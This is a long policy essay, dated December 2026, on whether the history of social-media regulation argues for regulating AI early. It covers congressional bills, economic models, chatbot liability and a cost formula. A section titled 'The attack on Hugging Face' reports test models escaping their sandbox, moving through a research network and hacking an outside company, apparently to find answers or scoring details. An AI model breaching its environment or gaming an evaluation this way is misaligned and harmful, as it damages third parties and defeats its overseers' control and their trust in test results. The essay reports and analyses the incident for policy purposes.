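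The American counterpart, the Kids Online Safety Act, would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022, a few months after Haugen's testimony, which Blumenthal describes as its origin. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024. A House committee approved a changed version that September, but the full House never voted on it.

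Senator Richard Blumenthal blames Meta, which he says spent millions to kill the bill (Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Whistleblower Hearing*). Meta disclosed lobbying on children's online privacy bills in 2024, when it spent $24.4 million on lobbying in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025). Disclosures don't break spending down by bill. The bill also had opponents with no stake in Meta. Civil liberties groups feared that platforms would remove lawful material to protect themselves, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, shared some of their concern about free speech.

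The bill is a difficult case for Kingdon's theory because it failed despite addressing a widely recognised problem, having a finished text and winning overwhelming support in one chamber. The theory's three conditions are easy to identify after a law has passed, but they are less useful for predicting which bills will pass unless the theory also accounts for who can block them.

### Timing or institutions?

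In the United States a bill must pass both chambers, and a House speaker who dislikes it can decline to schedule a vote. Bills also die when each two-year Congress ends. The GDPR took more than four years from draft to adoption, with a parliamentary election in the middle. An American bill that took that long would have had to be reintroduced. In Britain and Australia the government usually controls the lower house, so a bill that ministers want seldom dies there.

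Delay does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because Europe found it easier than Congress to act after 2015, even though its people used the same services and the companies lobbied there too. *David and Goliath* (2019) found that the five largest American technology companies together reported a lobbying budget only slightly smaller than that of all 166 non-governmental organisations in its sample, with Google alone reporting €6.25 million. Congress also failed to act when the companies were small. The school-blocking bill of 2006 passed the House and died in the Senate, while the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate and died in the House in 2024.

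Institutions therefore explain the difference between European and American legislation better than timing does, though the companies' nationality also matters. European politicians could regulate firms that employed relatively few of their voters and funded few of their campaigns, while American politicians faced a domestic industry that had become one of the country's largest.

Even in Congress, there is some evidence that timing matters. Congress passed its children's privacy law in 1998, when the industry was tiny, within about three months of the bill being introduced. Since then it has passed narrow laws on sex trafficking (2018), TikTok (2024) and intimate images, including AI-generated ones (2025), but no general law. This could mean that a broad law was easier to pass early, or only that narrow laws are easier to pass at any time, since the 1998 law covered only children under 13.

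A late law also may not achieve what an early one would have. The DMA can require WhatsApp to carry messages from other apps, but it can't restore the competitors that people abandoned ten years earlier.

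## The arguments for regulating AI early and for waiting

As of December 2026, Congress has passed none of the three serious bills before it on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Many of the people arguing over these bills agree that advanced AI could do great harm, but disagree about whether a rule adopted now would do more good than one adopted in a few years. Most of their reasons don't depend on what happened with social media.

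### Reasons to act early

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who study the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs about the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with a billion customers has to recover only $1. The leader can also extend its power to the products other companies build on its model. Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers before that happens.

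Ways of using a technology can become entrenched, as companies can. A group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes advised California's governor in 2025 that early design choices for the internet had been hard to change later, and that the opportunity to govern AI well might not stay open indefinitely. This justifies early rules only if people are making lasting choices about AI now and officials can tell which ones will last.

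A later law could not undo some harms. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that companies are building systems that act on their own, and that nobody knows how to ensure these systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction, and people could lose control of it permanently. In the earlier formula, an early rule is worthwhile when C < e × p × (L + H), so it can be justified even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose the rule costs 10, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent and the harm is 10,000. L is zero because no late rule would help. The right-hand side is then e × 100, so the rule is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being well aimed. Bengio and his colleagues proposed strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax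 if progress slows.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out the argument about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that in four years models had gone from hardly being able to program to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. For over a decade, capability has risen predictably with computing power. If that continues for another year or two, he expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to pass a law, so a legislature that waits for the danger to appear would pass its law too late.

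Delayed start dates add to the problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills, would take effect 18 months after it was signed, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If the president signed it in January 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until July 2028, just after Amodei's two years run out. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to the same mismatch and cites the failure on social media as a precedent.

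Public attention may also run out. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises what solving it would cost and gradually loses interest. If laws pass only during the alarm, supporters have to act before it fades. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thinks the window for AI policy is open now, but he warned in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that adopting the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn could "slam it shut" by forestalling stronger rules. His argument assumes that Congress is unlikely to return to a subject soon after passing a law on it.

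### Reasons to wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to figures like the 1 per cent chance of disaster, arguing in 2024 that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. There are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses differ enormously. If the true chance is 0.001 per cent, the right-hand side of the formula falls from e × 100 to e × 0.1, and a rule that costs 10 isn't worth adopting even if it is perfectly aimed. On this view, a government that can't tell which figure is closer to the truth shouldn't use the larger one to justify expensive rules.

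Rules written early may also leave out systems that turn out to matter. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

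Amodei held this view about AI until recently. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help make biological weapons, but much less clear how to test for that or prevent it, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that later laws could draw on that information. He now thinks that stage is over, partly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and in 2026 he argued for the binding rules he had opposed two years earlier.

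David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects to the effect on newcomers. In November he called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use regulation to keep competitors out. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him describing audits and evaluations as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If an audit costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. Sacks also thinks the system would fail completely for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Exempting those models would answer his objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

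Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that existing law already covers much of what people fear from AI. Most laws forbid an outcome whatever tool produces it, so a lender who refuses loans because of race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Agencies can already recall dangerous products and punish deception, and they know their own industries. On this view, Congress should find out where those powers fall short before it adds new ones. Lina Khan, who disagrees with Thierer about most regulation, supported this point in 2023 when she said as chair of the FTC that there was "no AI exemption" to existing laws. The argument is strongest for harms that resemble old ones. Its supporters have to show that existing law would cover a loss of control over AI, or that such a loss is too unlikely to need a new law.

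Waiting also makes sense if there will be time to react. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will spread slowly, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity took decades to transform factories. If AI follows that pattern, harms will appear while few people depend on the systems that cause them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use that time to build resilience, for example by strengthening cyberdefences and adding staff who understand AI, which would help in many possible futures.

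### How much evidence is enough

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. While the evidence is incomplete, they wrote, governments could encourage tests before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Several of them had proposed in 2024 that policymakers agree in advance which measures would follow which findings.

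*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, came out some months before the *Science* article and replied to the wider movement for evidence-based policy. It accepts that evidence is irreplaceable but argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can more easily document measurable harms that have happened before, and AI companies control much of the relevant data. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation.

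Supporters of early regulation worry that a clean record can be misleading. If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A government that waits for evidence of harm would probably conclude that the technology was safe. But a harmless technology would also have a clean record, so the same reasoning could justify restricting almost anything, which is why others insist on evidence.

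The practical proposals overlap a great deal. Casper and his colleagues list 15 measures for producing evidence, including model registers, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and Bommasani's group would accept many of them. The dispute is over whether to use stricter measures, such as a power to block a model, when tests are inconclusive. Casper's group fears that companies will benefit from the uncertainty, while those who want a high standard of evidence fear that officials will act on guesses.

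### Two economic models

Economists have formalised the choice between holding back a risky technology and using it while learning about it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), make these assumptions:

1. The new technology raises productivity growth in every industry that adopts it.
2. It may turn out to cause a disaster, with damage proportional to its productivity.
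3. After a disaster, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back.
4. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

"Regulating Transformative Technologies", a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, finds that industries should adopt a new technology gradually and speed up as the fear of disaster fades. Suppose people think there is a 30 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and the danger, if real, has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light each year. After five years without any sign of danger, their estimate falls to about 12 per cent (0.3 × 0.8⁵ ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8⁵)), and wider use becomes worth the risk. In the paper's model, if the damage is large enough, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The possible disaster grows along with the benefits, so society gains more by learning first.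 Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all of the damage. Regulating every industry the same way helps but generally isn't enough, since some industries carry more risk than others.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans instead assumes that regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI. This usually favours faster adoption. For example, suppose a harmful technology does 10 units of damage a year in full use, and regulators take two years on average to discover the harm. At a tenth of that use, it does 1 unit a year, but discovery takes 20 years on average. The expected damage before discovery is 20 units either way, so slower adoption only delays the discovery. If the technology turns out to be safe, a country that adopted it slowly has also missed most of its benefits in the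 meantime.

Gans's conclusion is strongest when society can withdraw the technology. If 30 per cent of users could never give it up, the damage after discovery would continue at 3 units a year in the country that adopted it fully and at 0.3 in the cautious one. The results of both models depend on how easily people can stop using AI, but the models make different assumptions about whether people can learn about its dangers without using it widely, for instance by testing it in a laboratory. Both assume that a regulator can set the speed of adoption directly, so they leave out the years that Congress takes to pass a law.

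### Where the law stands in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers disclose how they manage serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law, SB 53, will affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad. In Washington, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some proposals are narrow. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability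 proposal*).

All three broad bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
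| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended acts against third parties, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, and is still a discussion draft. The present Congress ends in early January, so supporters will almost certainly have to bring all three back in the next one. Meanwhile, the administration has relied on its own arrangements. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and the administration has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

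None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

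Supporters of overriding state laws argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so 50 sets of rules would multiply its costs, and the strictest state could set the rules for everyone. Opponents answer that states can act while Congress waits, and can correct a weak federal law. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Amodei takes a similar view of federal law in general (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). He adds that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

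Some of the pressure for speed limits comes from people who build the models. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

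Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to develop its successor. He suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next, so that four successors take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and no useful work happens during the waits.

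| Wait before each successor | Time to build all four |
|---|---|
| None | 225 days |
| 14 days | 281 days |
| 60 days | 465 days |
| 90 days | 585 days |

Without a wait, the gap between new models keeps shrinking. A 90-day wait would keep that gap from falling below 90 days, however good the models become at research. The real delay would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic has postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, and says it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready.

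The EU has already passed its AI law and is having trouble applying it. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, with enforcement by the Commission to start a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

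## How far the platform record carries over to AI

When politicians cite social media as a reason to regulate AI soon, they rely on the last of the five premises, that AI is similar enough to the platforms for the same delay to have the same result. Network effects made social networks hard to challenge, Section 230 protected them in court, and the public learned of many harms only years later. AI differs on all of these points, though the differences don't always make waiting safer.

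Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared 21 features of generative AI and social media and found that they share 12. For example, both record what users do and personalise what they show. Appel adapted the list from one meant for face-to-face conversation and gave every feature the same weight, so whether people create content in different places counts as much as whether a service connects its users to one another. Only social media connects its users, and network effects depend on that connection. People can switch chatbots without persuading their friends to switch too, so the usual reason for expecting one company to dominate the market is much weaker for chatbots.

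Appel accepts that the analogy is imperfect and applies it to content moderation, where it works best because both social media and AI companies have been accused of political bias. The paper recommends sensible measures, such as access for outside researchers, but doesn't test whether measures that helped with social media also help with AI. It also noted that social media companies relied on advertising while AI companies mostly sold subscriptions. That difference has shrunk since OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

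*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) relies on analogy alone. Sahoo wants developers to get permission before releasing new kinds of AI that affect culture, reversing the "deploy first, govern later" approach that the paper attributes to social media. Citing one work from 2014, Sahoo treats it as established that recommendation algorithms shifted elections, and infers that AI will have deeper effects by the same means. Researchers still dispute the algorithms' effects. During the 2020 American election, a team working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. Even if Sahoo is right about the harm, a permission rule might not have prevented it.

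### Deals that look like hiring

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology, without buying the company. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, another chatbot start-up, that August. American law requires companies to notify the authorities of large purchases of shares or assets, so regulators may never review a deal made up of job offers and a non-exclusive licence. By contrast, the FTC was able to review Facebook's purchase of Instagram before Facebook completed it.

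Britain's CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had taken on a team along with its know-how. It cleared the deal in September 2024 after finding that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few users and put little competitive pressure on Microsoft. British officials had also played down Instagram as a competitor when Facebook bought it, but with less excuse, since Instagram already had 80 million users. Blocking the Inflection deal would probably have had little effect.

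The CMA closed its review of Microsoft's multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in March 2025 because it found that Microsoft had not gained the kind of control that would make the partnership a merger. A federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who said Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud, but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was also buying computing power from Oracle and Amazon, though no authority had ordered the change.

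Delay hampers action on these deals even more than it did with Instagram, because a judge can order a company to sell an app but can't order engineers to return to a former employer. It is much less clear that the authorities have lost anything important yet, since several strong companies still compete to build the best models.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The European Commission has already acted on the missed-window claim in an AI case. WhatsApp used to let AI assistants such as ChatGPT talk to its users through the interface that airlines and shops use to message customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose assistants from that interface in January, leaving only its own, Meta AI. After the Commission objected, Meta let competitors back in March 2026 for a fee that the Commission considered as bad as a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to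 restore free access within five working days or risk fines of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, said that without it the market "could have tipped, as we saw in digital markets in the past" (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). To issue such an order, the Commission must show what looks at first sight like a violation, and an urgent risk of serious harm that it couldn't repair afterwards. Officials must therefore show that later action would fail, which most people who say regulators missed their chance never do.

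The order took just under eight months from Meta's announcement, while the Google shopping case took more than six and a half years. The order was faster partly because it only requires Meta to go back to what it was already doing. AOL and WhatsApp had to build connections to competitors, which they didn't want to do, and both did it slowly. The Commission had used interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, so this speed is still an exception.

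Meta says it will appeal, and complains that the Commission is letting OpenAI and other giants use for free a product that European companies pay for (ABC News, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The complaint is fair about who benefits, since the order makes no exception for large companies. The Commission's full decision rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified shutting them out (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

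It is unknown how much the order will achieve. If ChatGPT lost access to WhatsApp, people could still use it in its own app, whereas a social network is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it. A small, little-known assistant has more to lose. The search experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports the Commission on this point, because many Google users who tried Bing for two weeks kept it, and people can't try an assistant they never come across.

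### Suing over what a chatbot writes

Section 230 covers only content that someone else provided, and when a chatbot invents a false accusation, no one else has provided it. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026), which traces how courts have treated search engines, social media and generative AI, describes a chatbot that accused a law professor of sexual harassment based on a news story it had made up.

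AI companies can answer that users' prompts shape what a chatbot writes, and for that reason *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's output. No American court had ruled on the question by October 2025, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). An expert told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" didn't extend to AI-generated content. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 can cover generative AI platforms, but the decisions it cites are about AI that handles other people's content. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. The same court suggested in 2024 and 2026 that Meta might lose its protection where its AI rewrote advertisements. Judges have become more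 reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), but TNW (2026) went too far in reporting that courts had rejected it as a defence for chatbots.

The early stage of a lawsuit matters most. Judges dismissed the MySpace families' suits at that stage, so the families' lawyers never saw internal documents. In August 2026 the federal appeals court that let about 2,400 social media suits continue also ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick, who has long defended the law, objected in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that its main value was ending bad cases early. If other courts follow the ruling, people suing AI companies will get internal documents much sooner than Facebook's critics did.

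In at least one case, OpenAI has avoided asking a judge whether Section 230 covers AI output. When ChatGPT falsely linked a Georgia radio host to embezzlement, OpenAI chose not to rely on Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. It won in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The court found that, because of ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact, and that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors (Quinn Emanuel).

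Families of teenagers who killed themselves have had more success with claims that chatbots are defective products. In a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several such suits. Most courts have examined chatbot designs feature by feature, as they did with social media, but at least one has treated an entire chatbot as a product (*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026)). That makes it easier to sue over the whole conversation, because the company can less easily separate the chatbot's design from what it says.

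States began suing AI companies early. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and other states could adapt its arguments to their own consumer laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit also names Sam Altman, seeks up to $10,000 per violation under consumer law, and includes claims such as negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, according to Tech Policy Press. Florida sued three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, while most states sued Meta over harm to children in 2023, 17 years after Facebook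 opened to the public.

None of these suits needed a new law. In 2023 Senator Hawley proposed to exclude generative AI from Section 230, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. It would probably have had little effect on suits over a chatbot's own words, since judges already seem to be moving toward denying them Section 230 protection. European courts have also acted without a new law. In a preliminary ruling in May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about publishers in its AI summaries. The court reasoned that the summaries were new statements and did more than point users to existing pages.

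Liability is still a weak tool where the harm depends on a third person. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI says it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow is also contesting its free-speech defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If either defence succeeds, victims of similar crimes will need help from a legislature.

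### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI thinks they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated in August, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

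Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)).

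California had a law on such dangers. Since 1 January 2026 it has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. But the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, so OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. The rule would pass the generous test of aim, because it addressed dangerous behaviour by advanced models, but would fail the strict one. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the gap. Governor Newsom signed the bill only after legislators had softened it under industry pressure, and the compromise that made the law politically possible may also have narrowed it.

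The state's older laws were more useful. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the company's conduct was a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive. The state wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

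Criminal law may be harder to apply. In August a federal appeals court ruled in a different case that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Facebook used against Power Ventures, it is a person, not an AI agent, who accesses a computer (Techdirt's *Negligence stories*). Prosecutors would still have to decide which person at OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's servers, when apparently nobody there had told the agents to.

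The attack is somewhat encouraging for the Collingridge dilemma because the public learned within days that advanced models could do this, whereas Meta's research on teenage girls stayed inside the company until a leak in 2021. But officials can't count on such warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that have disclosed models escaping their test environments, and KQED points out that the others may have had escapes they didn't disclose.

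| AI measure | Liveness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block Microsoft's deal with Inflection | Formally considered and rejected, by Britain in 2024 | Small |
| Keep rival assistants on WhatsApp | Adopted by the EU in 2026, as a temporary order | Unknown |
| Exclude generative AI from Section 230 | Formally proposed in 2023 but never decided | Small |
| Make developers report serious incidents | Adopted by California, in force from 2026 | Small so far |

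### Running the numbers for AI

The earlier formula helps to weigh the other differences between AI and the platforms. Acting early is worthwhile when C, the cost of the rule, is less than e × p × (L + H), the loss the rule is expected to prevent.

Only a few companies can build the most capable models. This lowers C, because a regulator can inspect those developers instead of thousands of websites. The advantage shrinks once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, since no authority can recall the copies.

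Some leaders of AI companies are asking for rules, but the platform record gives reason to doubt that this will make a law easier to pass. Mark Zuckerberg publicly asked for new internet rules in 2019, and Congress still passed no general law. Rules that a company requests may also suit that company better than its competitors, which adds to C.

AI is changing faster than the platforms did. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that continued, models would make about eight years of progress at the earlier pace during the four years it took to pass a law like the GDPR. Faster progress makes acting late more harmful, but it also lowers e, the chance that a rule is well aimed, because a detailed early rule goes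 out of date sooner.

The worst possible harms from AI, such as permanent loss of control over it, would raise H far above its level in any of the platform cases. Suppose the harm is less likely than in the earlier example but much worse, with C at 10, p at 0.1 and L + H at 400. The expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × 400 = 40. Acting early is better if 10 < e × 40, so e must exceed 0.25. The platform record suggested that early rules are well aimed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so acting early is better throughout that range, though only narrowly at 30 per cent.

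But a national rule can't stop a developer in another country. If a quarter of the expected loss comes from developers abroad, the rule can prevent at most three-quarters of it, and e must exceed 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. Competition between countries could raise the threshold further if strict rules moved development abroad.

The formula also leaves out the lasting damage that a bad early rule can do. Let K be the extra cost of a badly aimed rule that nobody manages to repeal. The cost of acting early is then C + (1 − e) × (p × (L + H) + K), and acting early is worthwhile only if e exceeds (C + K) ÷ (p × (L + H) + K).

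| K | e must exceed | Cost of acting early if e = 0.3 | Cost of acting early if e = 0.5 | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 38 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 52 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 66 | 50 | 40 |

With K at 10, whether acting early is the better choice depends on where the true figure lies in the 30 to 50 per cent range. With K at 20 or more, acting early is never the better choice within that range. An expiry date keeps K low. The FCC's condition on AOL would have lapsed after five years, and the WhatsApp order will lapse by 2029 even if it turns out to be a mistake.

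The result is even more sensitive to p, the chance of harm. If p is 2 per cent instead of 10, the expected loss from waiting is only 8, less than the rule costs. If p is 2 per cent but the loss is 4,000, the expected loss from waiting is 80, and e need only exceed 0.125.

An early rule can also be worth having because officials learn from it. In the example with K at 0, each extra 10 percentage points of e saves 4 units on average. A reporting duty that raised e for the next law from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore be worth adopting if it cost less than 4 units, as long as the next law came before the harm. Officials would learn more from California's reporting duty if it covered escapes during testing, which legislators could add to the existing law.
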